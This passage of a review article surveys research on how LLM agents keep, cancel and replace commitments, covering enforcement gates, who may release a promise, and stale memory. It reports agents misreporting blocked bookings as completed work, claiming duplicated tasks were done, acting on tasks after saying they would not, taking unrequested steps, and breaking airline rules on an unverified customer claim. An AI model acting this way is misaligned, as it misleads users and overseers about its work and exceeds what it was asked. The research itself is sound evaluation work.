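A false "done" mark does the same damage. The researchers inserted random errors into the gate's record. Among projects with exactly one error, a false "done" mark ruined all 12 that had one, a missing "done" mark ruined 7 of 14, and a missing prerequisite ruined none of 16. With a false "done" mark, the agent usually followed the instruction and skipped the step, so the gate had nothing to refuse and nobody received a warning. Recomputing the finished steps from the log of accepted bookings would have corrected all 43 affected decisions at the lowest error rate and 103 of 105 at the next-lowest. This is a practical reason to derive status from events, as the event calculus does, and to keep the log where errors in the working record can't affect it.

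Some errors arose when the model converted the plan into a record. In 1,280 projects with Qwen3-235B and the gate, the agent failed to carry out 68 steps that were ready. The record had wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked, and in 21 of those cases the agent tried to make the right booking but the gate rejected it. Often the record still listed a cancelled step as a prerequisite, or lacked the code needed to book a step. A simple check for missing codes, cancelled prerequisites and circular dependencies flagged every affected project. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the gate in flagged projects with instructions, which the agent can override.

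When the gate refuses an action, the agent's reply can also mislead the user. In the original design, the agent learned of a refusal only on the next turn, after it had replied. The gate refused 86 bookings from the smaller model, and in 70 of those cases the reply looked like a report of completed work. When the agent learned of the refusal within the same turn and could rewrite its reply, this happened in none of 89 refusals, and the success rate stayed about the same.

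A gate that checks only status can let through work that nobody requested. With real tools, when asked for a blocked step, the smaller model sometimes carried out the prerequisites and then the step itself. The gate allowed this because each action was valid by the time the agent took it. A stricter gate that also refused every step except the one requested eliminated these errors and scored 0.96 instead of 0.88, though with 50 projects the difference could be due to chance.

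### When enforcement pays

The gate also helped on tau2-bench, an existing test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The booking tools do not check the airline's cancellation rules. The gate raised Qwen3-235B's success from 0.39 to 0.54 and cut the number of rule-breaking changes from 26 to none. Showing the agent the relevant facts and rules brought success to 0.52, with four rule-breaking changes. A warning, which the agent could override, brought success to 0.49, with eight rule-breaking changes. In one of those eight, the customer claimed a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent went ahead with it "as a goodwill gesture".

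The same gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which scored 0.73 without it and 0.755 with it. That model attempted a change the gate could catch in only 7 of 200 runs, compared with 24 of 100 for the larger model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested different gates on the same airline tasks and found a similar pattern. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 tasks in which the gates intervened, but the gates added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules.

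On PM-Bench, which tests whether agents act on later cues, enforcement made one agent worse. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the transcript alone, but 0.55 with a gate that refused actions when the matcher judged that the task wasn't due. The gate refused about 22 actions per run, and 17 of them were due. Qwen3-235B scored higher with a checklist (0.77) than with the gates (0.70 to 0.72).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement helps when the agent often makes errors that the recorded status can reveal and the gate interprets requests and status accurately. A second purchase under the same chair commitment is an error of this kind. But deciding whether "sort out the chairs" refers to that commitment requires interpreting language, and a gate may be no better at that than the agent. The researchers recommend that a gate show which step it has matched to the request, and ask the user when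 the match is unclear.

### How far the findings extend to newer models

Each project in the study took place in one conversation with a scripted, cooperative user. Zhang and colleagues did not test work across several sessions, promises that expire, budgets, conflicting obligations or teams of agents, and the tools in the study never failed. An agent that works for weeks will meet most of these conditions. Tests on newer models have examined related errors, but not the case where the user mentions a finished task again under a new number.

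*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) presents HSC-Bench, in which one model starts a task and another takes over, much as a new session would. In 19 tasks from a simulated order service, the handover notes listed an address update as already complete. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, made 114 attempts in total. Only a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model repeated the update, once each and in the same task. The low rate is encouraging, but in the task the paper describes, only a final report remained, so the model had less reason to mistake old work for a new request.

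*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) bears more directly on cancelled work. Its controlled study used 54 synthetic tasks, each run once normally and under four changes that invalidated a fact the action depended on, such as an expiry, a new version or a cancelled branch. A Qwen model went ahead in 207 of 215 flagged cases, Anthropic's Fable in 8 of 128, and its Sonnet in none of 215. But Sonnet completed only 22 of the 54 valid actions, and a GPT model completed none, so a low count may mean that the model rarely acted at all rather than that it noticed the change. Fable's result is more informative because it completed 26 of 33 valid actions.

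Agents may also repeat an action when its outcome is unclear. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services such as billing and email. Sometimes a service carried out a request but its confirmation never reached the agent. The six frontier models usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these cases. When the request was still in transit during the check, they found nothing, tried again and created a duplicate in 56% of cases. After a timeout, asking a supplier whether an order exists is therefore reliable only if the supplier has had time to record the order. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of cases. The agent saw no error, so checking after errors could not have prevented them.

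The agents rarely noticed, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate. Explicit wording made a difference, as with the one-off rule in the procurement projects. Each task ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplicate rate after failures that a check could resolve rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier ones.

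The most effective remedy was to make every service accept idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label that a client sends with a request, and the service acts only once on each label. With this change, agents used keys in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

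A key would also prevent repeats caused by the fresh-order hazard, but only if it were tied to the commitment. In the procurement projects, every mention of a step had a new work-order number, so a key based on that number would not have stopped the repeats. If an agent creates one key when it agrees to order the chairs and stores it with the commitment, a second attempt on Thursday will retrieve Wednesday's order instead of placing another. The agent should create a new key only when the user wants more chairs.

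## Who may cancel an agent's promise?

In most of the tests described so far, the agent worked for one user, so any cancellation came from the person to whom it had made the promise. But companies also put agents in shared chat channels, where a whole team can give them instructions. Suppose Alice asks an agent to order 30 chairs once the budget is approved. The agent agrees, and the next day her colleague Bob writes "don't bother with the chairs". If the agent obeys Bob, Alice may never get her chairs, but if it ignores every cancellation, it will order them even after Alice herself cancels. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models handle such messages.

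### Standing depends on the promise, not on rank

Wei and colleagues use "standing" for the power to release an agent from a particular promise. The creditor has it, and so does anyone the creditor has named to decide. The operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the agent, can give it to others through its policy. For a commitment c with creditor y and policy π, the people with standing are:

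St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c}

The same person can have standing to cancel one promise but not another. Bob can release the agent from sending a report that he asked for, but not from ordering Alice's chairs. If Alice goes on leave and writes "Bob can decide about the chairs", he gains standing over that order. Alice's manager has no standing over it unless Alice or the policy grants it. Singh's release operation follows the same principle, since only the creditor or the group can perform it.

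Other designs rank people instead. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) places users in a strict hierarchy with fixed levels of authority, and the agent gives more weight to those at higher levels. Ranking is a natural way to settle conflicting instructions. But if rank also decided who could release a promise, any manager could cancel the promise about Alice's chairs, while a junior colleague she had put in charge of them could not.

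### What each kind of message can do

The right response also depends on what the speaker says. The examples below apply the distinctions drawn by Wei and colleagues to the chairs.

| Message | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct release | "Don't order the chairs" | Drop the promise if the speaker has standing; otherwise keep it |
| Hint | "Looks like we won't need chairs" | The same as for a direct release |
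| Second-hand report | "Alice told me she doesn't need them" | Ask Alice |
| Factual claim | "The supplier has closed down" | Check the claim |
| Reinstatement | "Go ahead with Alice's chairs after all", once Alice has cancelled | Act only if the speaker has standing |

A second-hand report can't release the agent from its promise, but it is evidence that Alice, the creditor, may have done so. Making a factual claim requires no standing, because anyone can supply evidence. If the claim is true, the agent should drop the promise and tell Alice why. Reinstating a promise would undo the creditor's release, so it requires the same standing as releasing the agent.

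Simpler rules fail in some of these cases. An agent that always follows whoever spoke last will abandon its promise to order Alice's chairs if Bob tells it to, and will order them if Bob says "go ahead" after Alice has cancelled.

### Fifteen situations in a company chat channel

In each test episode, a team member asked the agent to do something once a condition held, such as archiving a folder once an audit had closed. The researchers wrote the agent's promise themselves so that it was the same in every version. The cancellation came after some unrelated messages. Either one or twenty steps later, the agent received an automated notice that the condition was met. The agent could see everyone's title and manager, check facts with a tool, and message the creditor, who gave a truthful scripted reply.

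Fifteen versions, which the paper calls cells, differed in who spoke and what kind of message they sent. The speaker could be the creditor, a delegate the creditor had named, another colleague, the creditor's manager or a bot. In one version nobody cancelled. The researchers ran each cell with every combination of two delays, eight task types and three wordings, both with and without a policy, for a total of 1,440 episodes. They used two task types for tuning and reported results on the 1,080 episodes from the other six.

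Under the policy, only the requester or someone they had named could cancel a request, and the agent had to check a cancellation from anyone else with the requester. Managers had no automatic right to cancel. Companies could reasonably differ on what a manager may cancel, so the researchers left managers' direct cancellations and hints out of the error rates when there was no policy.

They counted two kinds of error. In an unauthorised release, the agent drops a promise because someone without standing told it to, and it doesn't ask the creditor. In an override, the agent carries out a promise after someone with standing has released it. A low rate of one error is hard to interpret without the rate of the other, as is also true of acting on closed tasks and dropping open ones.

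Each entry below gives the rate without the policy, then with it.

| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled | Unauthorised release | Override | Obeyed a colleague's reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8%, 6% | 18%, 13% | 67%, 62% | 94%, 89% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8%, 6% | 19%, 5% | 53%, 43% | 100%, 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64%, 67% | 61%, 56% | 32%, 25% | 67%, 44% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36%, 28% | 58%, 24% | 21%, 49% | 72%, 44% |
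| Qwen3.8-27B | 31%, 25% | 64%, 21% | 4%, 8% | 72%, 11% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17%, 17% | 28%, 1% | 0%, 0% | 8%, 0% |

### Small models lose the cancellation, and larger ones obey anyone

Without a policy, Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69% of runs after the creditor had cancelled directly. In one, it replied "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", then booked the room a few turns later when the agenda became final. Under the policy, Gemma asked the creditor, received confirmation of the cancellation, and acted anyway in 14% of runs in which the creditor had cancelled directly.

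Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol rarely made this error, but they deferred to whoever spoke. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague directly cancelled it, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. When the manager cancelled, the rates were 97% and 100%. The models seldom checked with anyone first. The policy corrected most of this behavior. Strict accuracy, which also requires telling the creditor when a delegate cancels or a true fact makes the task impossible, rose from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol.

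The agents would have dropped some of these promises anyway, as the first column of the table shows. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when someone without the authority to cancel them had tried to, so it was mostly losing track of promises rather than obeying the cancellations.

One type of task also inflated these baseline rates. The agent was told to post an announcement but wasn't given the text. Several models sensibly asked for it, but the scripted creditor only confirmed that the post was still wanted, so the models never posted it. Every promise that gpt-6.1-sol dropped when nobody had cancelled came from this type of task. Wei and colleagues call it a defect of the template and report that their conclusions hold without it. With these tasks removed, gpt-6.1-sol's rate of unauthorised release was 27%, and its baseline rate was zero.

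The sender's rank mattered most when a message left room for doubt. Without a policy, gpt-6.1-sol asked the creditor in 89% of runs after a second-hand report from a colleague, but never after one from the manager. The three smallest models and gpt-6-luna asked in at most 10% of runs, whoever made the report. Those four models also used the tool for checking factual claims in at most 35% of runs, compared with 65% for gpt-6.1-sol.

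When the creditor had cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, every model except gpt-6.1-sol usually obeyed the colleague. In 83% of runs, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the task immediately, without waiting for the condition that was supposed to trigger it.

The conversations were scripted and in English, and most models ran with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the override rate without a policy fell from 67% to 33% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 9% for Gemma, but both models made more unauthorised releases. Reasoning seems to have helped them remember the cancellation but not judge whether the speaker was entitled to make it.

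### Which information corrects which error

To find out what the models lacked, Wei and colleagues removed the policy and supplied pieces of correct information. One version added a general rule that only the person promised, or someone they name, can release the agent. Another showed the agent, after every message, a record of the open commitment, its creditor and any delegates. A third added a status line, which changed from "open" to "released by" and the person's name when someone entitled to cancel did so.

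| Information supplied | gpt-6-luna: unauthorised release | gpt-6-luna: override | Gemma: unauthorised release | Gemma: override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 21% | 19% | 53% |
| General rule | 55% | 33% | 13% | 46% |
| Record naming the creditor | 19% | 37% | 3% | 74% |
| The same record with a status line | 10% | 3% | 3% | 32% |

The general rule helped the larger models more. It cut the rate of unauthorised release from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% for gpt-6.1-sol. Naming the creditor cut the rate further, to 10% for Qwen3.8-27B and 0% for gpt-6.1-sol.

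The record that named the creditor raised the override rate for Gemma, gpt-6-luna and Llama. The record still listed the commitment as open after Alice had cancelled, and the agents acted on it. The status line was the only information that reduced override substantially. It also stopped gpt-6-luna from obeying reinstatements, but Qwen3.5-9B still obeyed them in 89% of runs. Llama was an exception throughout, with an override rate of 58% even when the status line was correct.

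A list of who asked for what is therefore a risky partial measure, because it can be worse than no list if nobody updates it when a creditor cancels.

### When the agent keeps the record itself

A deployed agent has no researcher to supply the correct status. Wei and colleagues therefore gave five of the models tools for recording promises and changes to them, and showed each model its own record after every message. They left out gpt-6.1-sol because it had no override to correct. They instructed the agent to record every change but didn't explain who could release a promise.

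Without a policy, the override rate fell to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, 4% for Gemma and zero for gpt-6-luna. But in 42% to 85% of runs, the agents also recorded a release when someone without the authority to cancel did so, and they now followed their records more closely, including these wrong entries. After subtracting the baseline, the rate of unauthorised release rose from 11% to 55% for Gemma and from 9% to 67% for Qwen3.5-9B. The lower override rates are therefore weaker evidence of improvement than they appear, since an agent that accepts everyone's cancellations will also accept the creditor's.

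The policy told them which cancellations to record.

| Model | False releases recorded, without and with policy | Strict accuracy with policy, without and with record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 46% | 44%, 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 84%, 14% | 59%, 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85%, 68% | 35%, 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 42%, 0% | 49%, 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77%, 1% | 63%, 73% |

All five models scored higher with both the policy and the record than with the policy alone, though only gpt-6-luna's gain was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The researchers wrote the first entry for each agent, so these results don't show whether the agents would have recorded the promise correctly themselves.

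### Why the creditor decides

The creditor rule comes from the philosophy of promising. Owens (2006) argues in *A Simple Theory of Promising* that people want promises partly because they want authority over what someone else does, not just information about it. Suppose you tell a friend that you will miss a party because your doctor expects you to be ill in bed. If the doctor is wrong, you may go, though perhaps you should warn your friend. If you had promised your friend that you would stay away, you might have to stay away, even though your friend's information was no better.

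On this view, if you promise someone a lift home, they get to decide whether you must drive them, whether their reasons are good or bad. You can't refuse just because you think the walk would be good for them. Similarly, Bob may be right that the office has enough chairs, which gives him a reason to talk to Alice, but he can't release the agent from its promise.

Stephen Darwall also ties the power to cancel a promise to the particular person who received it. *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* distinguishes the creditor's individual authority from the authority every member of the moral community has to hold others to their general moral duties. A colleague can object if the agent lies to Alice, but this authority doesn't let the colleague cancel the agent's promises to her.

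In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) holds that when people make a commitment together, by default they can only rescind it together, unless they have an understanding such as "You decide where we go". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment between its maker and its recipient. The agent therefore can't cancel its promise alone. Strictly, Alice can't either, but people and their assistants normally have an understanding that the person who made a request may withdraw it.

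Gilbert's default is more useful when two people make a request together. If Alice and Bob agree to hold a workshop and ask the agent to book a room for it, probably neither should be able to cancel the booking alone. The definition of standing that Wei and colleagues use has only one creditor per promise, so it doesn't cover this case. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on assistants that affect several people and still lists conflicts between principals (the people an agent acts for) as future work.

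An undertaking can allow either party to cancel it. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, compares a promise to a lock with one key, which the creditor holds. Other undertakings have two keys, so the person who owes the result can also end the obligation by telling the creditor. An operator could use this arrangement for minor tasks, where an agent might say "I'll watch the price until I tell you I've stopped". The user would then know that the agent may withdraw but must tell them if it does.

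Creditors, the people to whom promises are made, can also try to give up their power to cancel them. Owens discusses a smoker who gets the only tobacconist in town to promise not to sell them cigarettes, even if they later ask to be released. Owens finds it hard to say whether the tobacconist would wrong the smoker by giving in. The same problem arises when a user tells an agent "block my shopping account until Friday, whatever I say" and then changes their mind on Wednesday. The creditor rule doesn't settle whether that change of mind cancels the promise.

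### When a manager has real authority

Suppose Carol manages the team's budget and tells the agent not to buy any furniture. She can't cancel the agent's promise to Alice about the chairs unless the policy lets her, but the agent shouldn't spend money that she has forbidden it to spend.

Owens (2016) describes in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* how promises and orders can both create obligations, and how these can conflict. A good reason for breaking a promise doesn't release you from it. If you promise to have lunch with one friend and then promise to help another move house at the same time, you may be right to help with the move, but you would still be breaking your promise to the first friend and would owe them an explanation.

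By the same reasoning, Carol's order gives the agent a good reason not to buy the chairs, but the agent still owes them to Alice. It should tell Alice about the order and keep the promise open. If Carol lifts the ban a month later, the agent can order the chairs without a new request. If the policy had let managers release the agent from its promises and Carol had done so, the promise would have ended, and lifting the ban would not revive it. An agent that only checks who has the higher rank would treat the two cases alike. Wei and colleagues tested cases where a manager cancelled a team member's request, but not cases where a manager restricted a budget or another resource under the manager's control.

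### When the creditor can't be reached

Asking the creditor is the right response to a second-hand report, but Alice may be ill, on a flight or no longer with the company. Wei and colleagues didn't test what happens when the creditor doesn't answer, because theirs always did. Nobody else replied, though, so their runs give some idea of what an agent does when its question goes unanswered. When a colleague falsely claimed that a task was impossible, gpt-6.1-sol often found that the claim was wrong, asked the colleague or the manager whether it still held, received no reply and did nothing. In half of its false-claim runs without a policy, it checked the claim and still dropped the promise.

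Philosophers also disagree about promises to absent people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Stacey Taylor argues that theories like Owens's can't account for promises to people who are dead or absent, who can't exercise the authority a promise gives them. Albrecht allows someone who makes a promise to act as a proxy for the person they made it to, but only if they are already responsible for that person, as a parent is for a young child. An agent has no such responsibility for Alice, so it shouldn't decide on her behalf that she no longer wants the chairs.

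A promise therefore stays open while its creditor is away, but the agent may still need to decide whether to act before she replies. The simplest solution is to name a delegate in advance. Without one, the agent could compare the harm of acting on a promise she has cancelled with the harm of neglecting one she still wants kept. If the supplier accepts returns, the agent can order the chairs when the budget is approved and tell Alice that someone had reported a cancellation. An email to a client can't be recalled, so it may be better to wait before sending one. If Alice has left the company, the operator can transfer the promise to whoever took over her work, as Singh's "assign" operation allows.

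### When the task is unlawful or harmful

The creditor rule determines who can release a promise, but it doesn't require the agent to keep every unreleased promise. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that a promise to do something unlawful in itself never binds. Seana Shiffrin, a contemporary philosopher, takes a similar view of promises to do something inherently immoral. Owens disagrees, citing the example of someone who promises to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery. If the robbers release the driver beforehand, the driver has one less wrong to worry about, which suggests that the promise was binding even though the driver ought to have broken it.

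An agent should refuse the harmful task on either view, and it doesn't need the creditor's permission. On Grotius's view the agent never owed the result, while on Owens's it is breaking a promise for good reason and owes the creditor an explanation. Explaining the refusal is sensible in both cases, because otherwise the creditor may go on expecting the result.

Someone who can't cancel an agent's promise can still give the agent a reason to stop. Suppose Alice asks the agent to email a report to a client, and Bob warns that the report contains patients' medical records. Bob can't release the agent from its promise, but the agent should check the file before sending anything. If he is right, the agent should hold the email and tell Alice. The promise still stands, so the agent can send the email once she has removed the records.

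## What should happen when a new instruction replaces an old one?

Many changes to a request alter the result the user wants without ending the task, as when the user changed the chair order from 40 to 30. Such a change supersedes the old commitment by releasing the agent from it and creating a new one. The agent has to record both steps. If it records only the release, it will order no chairs, and if it records only the new commitment, it may order 70.

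### Telling a replacement from other changes

In the table below, the agent has promised to order 40 chairs but hasn't ordered any yet.

| Message | Kind of change | What the agent owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Make it 30" | Supersession | 30 chairs |
| "Forget the chairs" | Cancellation | Nothing |
| "I wrote 40, but I meant 14" | Correction | 14 chairs |
| "Get five desks as well" | Addition | 40 chairs and five desks |
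| "Order another 40 for the other office" | Repeat order | Two orders of 40 chairs |

A new instruction can replace an old one because the user changed their mind, or correct one that was wrong from the start. Suppose a user asks for 40 chairs on Monday and gives a different number on Tuesday. If they changed their mind, they did want 40 on Monday, but if 40 was a slip, they never did. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a test of web agents, builds its revisions from corrections, in which the simulated user gives a wrong date, product or quantity and fixes it later.

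Another paper with almost the same title, *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), defines the changes formally. G is the set of things the user currently wants, and each message edits it:

- Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): G becomes G \ {g}
- Replace(g, g′): G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

This notation can't express a repeat order, because adding "order 40 chairs" to a set that already includes it changes nothing. A system that tracks commitments therefore needs to give each one its own identifier, so that two orders with the same wording stay separate.

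A later message about chairs may not replace an earlier one, since the user might only be complaining about the 40 chairs in the old office. *DuplexLedger* (2026), which tests memory in speech agents, lets a new entry replace an old one only if both concern the same item, the new one came later, and the system is confident enough that the speaker meant an update.

Deciding what counts as the same item is also error-prone. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) reports a memory system that filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health. When the user caught a cold, the system overwrote the allergy with the cold. Similarly, an agent that stores a single "furniture order" could lose an earlier request for chairs when someone asks for desks.

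### When only part of the request changes

"Make it 30" changes the quantity but not the supplier or the budget condition. Rescheduling, which PM-Bench includes among its tasks, changes only the trigger. If the agent stores the new commitment as "order 30 chairs", it loses the condition and may order them before anyone approves the budget. The new entry should restate everything that still applies: 30 chairs, from the same supplier, once the budget is approved.

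An experiment with web agents supports restating the whole request. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents 181 web tasks in which the user adds or changes requirements along the way. Some changes are conditional, such as accepting an overnight flight only if daytime flights cost over $150 more. On a subset of the tasks, the researchers compared ways for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to handle each change. When the agent kept its place in the browser and continued from the original series of messages, it met 64.7% of the requirements. When it received one rewritten instruction instead, it met 71.8% and needed fewer steps. Resetting the browser lowered the score to 58.6%, because the agent had to repeat earlier work.

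Agents also need to decide how much earlier work a change affects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) tests strategies for this on DeepSeek-V3, an older model. When the user replaced part of a request, starting over scored 3.08 for quality but wasted 10.8 actions on average. Going back only to the earliest action that conflicted with the change scored 2.93 and wasted 0.8. Ignoring the change scored 1.50. *GitHarness* (2026) makes it easier to go back partway by storing each version of the requirements with the work done under it, as programmers do with code.

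### Chains, late changes and withdrawn replacements

A user may replace a request several times. If they ask for 40 chairs, then change the order to 30 and later to 35, only the commitment to order 35 is open. An agent that finds the entry for 40 and follows one link to its replacement will stop at 30, so it needs to keep following links until it reaches an entry that has no replacement.

A change can also arrive after the work is done. Suppose the agent orders 30 chairs on Wednesday and the user writes "make it 25" on Thursday. The commitment to order 30 is already fulfilled, so there is nothing left to replace. The user now wants the existing order changed, which gives the agent a new task, such as getting the supplier to remove five chairs or take them back. An agent that treats the message as an ordinary replacement will order 25 more and leave the office with 55. If the supplier refuses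 any change, the agent should tell the user, who may prefer to keep all 30.

The right response is less obvious when the user withdraws a replacement. After changing an order from 40 chairs to 30, the user might write "forget the 30 chairs" or "ignore my last message". The first message withdraws the purchase, so the agent should buy no chairs. In set notation, Replace has already removed the 40 chairs and Delete now removes the 30. "Ignore my last message" withdraws only the change, so the user wants 40 again. If a message could mean either, the agent should ask which the user meant.

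The old commitment also stays cancelled if the new instruction turns out to be impossible. Suppose the user changes an order from 40 chairs to 30, but the supplier sells chairs only in packs of 20. The agent can't order 30, and it shouldn't go back to 40 because the user has already rejected that number. It should report the problem and let the user choose.

*When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) describes a life cycle for instructions in which "just this once" suspends a rule for a limited time. The rule then applies again, whereas a revoked rule stays revoked. If a user with the rule "ask before sending" tells the agent to send one email without asking, the agent should still ask before sending the next one. Recording the exception as a revocation would remove the safeguard permanently.

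### Three ways to store a replacement

A memory system can overwrite the old entry, append a new one with a date, or mark the old entry as replaced and link it to the new one.

| Method | What the store contains after Tuesday | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | Order 30 | Nobody can recover a wrongly replaced entry |
| Append | Order 40 (Monday); order 30 (Tuesday) | The agent may act on either entry or on both |
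| Mark and link | Order 40 (replaced by the next entry); order 30 (open) | The agent may retrieve the old entry without its mark |

Dates help only if the system records the right ones. Valid time is the period in which something was true, and recorded time is when the system stored it. If the agent doesn't read Tuesday's message until Thursday, after it has ordered 40 chairs, the new instruction is valid from Tuesday but recorded on Thursday.

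| Number of chairs | When the user wanted it (valid time) | When the agent stored it (recorded time) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Monday to Tuesday | Monday |
| 30 | From Tuesday | Thursday |

On Wednesday the user wanted 30 chairs, but the agent's store contained only the request for 40. The agent needs the valid times to work out that the order is ten chairs too large. Anyone investigating the mistake needs the recorded times to see that the agent hadn't yet read the change.

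*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured what happens when updates arrive out of order, using 468 facts that had changed over the years, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A store that overwrote each fact with whatever arrived last returned the current value 97.2% of the time when updates arrived in order. This fell to 72.9% when, for a quarter of the facts, the newest value arrived before the one it replaced. A store that overwrote an entry only if the new one had a later date stayed at 97.2%, but fell to 48.8% when Murshed scrambled the dates. An agent that collects requests from email and chat should therefore compare the times people sent them, provided those times are reliable.

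### What experiments on stored facts show

Most research on outdated memory, including StaleBench, covers facts rather than commitments. An unmentioned change can make a fact outdated, but it doesn't usually end a commitment. The findings on retrieval probably apply to commitments too, since an agent searches for both kinds of entry in the same way.

Murshed's main result is that two language models answered fewer questions correctly when a store returned old values along with current ones. The study compared two retrieval methods that always returned the same entry first, and that entry was correct for nearly every question. One method removed the older versions, while the other returned them further down the list. When the entries had no dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the old versions and 32.7% with them. GLM-4.6 scored 97.9% and 68.4%. Showing the year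 of each entry almost eliminated the difference.

When a fact has been updated more than once, choosing the newest search result can fail because the search may return too few entries to include the current version. Taking the newer of the two best matches gave the current value for 96.7% of facts with two versions, but only 53.3% of those with three or more.

Marking entries as replaced worked as well as overwriting them when the system correctly recognised which entries described the same fact, though it made the store about twice as large. But the marks help only if the search uses them. Graphiti, a widely used memory system, correctly marked most outdated facts, but its default search did not use the marks. In a test on 150 facts, it returned the current value first for 34.7% of questions. When Murshed made the search prefer entries still marked as valid, this rose to 83.3%.

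An agent may keep acting on a memory even when it can identify that memory as outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. In each scenario, the agent must say whether the old fact still holds, respond to a request that wrongly assumes it does, and handle an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan, that depends on the change.

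The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly. When both remarks concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives, Qwen3.5-27B identified the outdated fact in 76% of cases but applied the change in only 39%. Gemini identified it in 92% but resisted the false assumption in only 30%. An agent could likewise accept the old number if a colleague asks "when are the 40 chairs arriving?" after the user has changed the order to 30. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

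The gap also appeared when agents changed course during a task. In the DynaRev experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol satisfied 58.7% of the requirements in a revision when its next few actions fitted the change and 46.5% when they didn't. An agent's acknowledgement of a new instruction, such as "OK, 30 chairs", is therefore weak evidence that it will carry the instruction out.

Chao and colleagues reduced the problem by deciding whether to retire old entries when new information arrived, instead of waiting until someone asked. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the system still applied the change in fewer than half the cases. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated facts and rejecting false assumptions.

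This method would need a restriction for commitments, because an agent can't release itself from a promise by guessing what the user now wants. After an office move, the system could flag the chair order and ask the user about it, but it should mark the order as replaced only when someone entitled to change it has done so.

An explicit "make it 30" should be easier to handle than these hints. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, found that leading models scored 100% on simple statements that one value had replaced another when they could see the whole history. On real conversations, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of questions about changed facts with the full history, but 77% with only 300 characters of its own notes. In a smaller test with 25 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% as the history grew from about two sessions to 48. Allowing 24 times as much space for notes didn't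 help.

Patel attributes these losses to the difficulty of maintaining memory under updates. But in the examples given, the models had forgotten the fact altogether, so some of the decline is probably ordinary forgetting. For an agent, forgetting a new instruction but remembering the old one would be worse than forgetting both, because the agent would carry out the wrong task instead of none.

### Old restrictions that agents don't check

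A link to the new entry is useful only if the agent follows it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short memories and let them check the source records of two before making a decision. One memory was that a discount had lost customers and that the company must not use it again. A later record had withdrawn this ban, and an agent that checked the memory's source would see the withdrawal.

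The six Claude and GPT models in the main tests checked that source in about one run in five. They followed the outdated ban in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a purchasing scenario. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to open the right record, the models made the decision it supported in 145 of 150 runs, compared with 34 when they chose the checks themselves. This means they could use the new information but rarely looked for it. Adding the date of the latest record to each memory made little difference. In a related test, a general instruction to check memories that limit a possible action raised the share of correct decisions by 89.3 percentage points.

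This result probably applies well to commitments, because a ban is more like a commitment than a fact about a cyclist is. An agent that retrieves "order 40 chairs" should see in the same record that an order for 30 has replaced it.

An agent can also follow the old instruction because of where it appears. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that models give instructions priority over text returned by tools, partly to protect against malicious web pages. An outdated project file keeps this priority, while the current code reaches the agent only as tool output. Similarly, if the standing instructions say "order 40 chairs" and the change to 30 is in an email that the agent reads with a tool, the old number has higher priority.

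Adding the new instruction below the old one may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying to read files when it had no tools. Adding an exception below the original rule fixed two of four cases. Moving the exception above the rule and stating that it took precedence fixed all four, though four cases are too few to show that this works reliably. Removing the replaced instruction from the agent's context would avoid the conflict.

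### Subtasks of a replaced task

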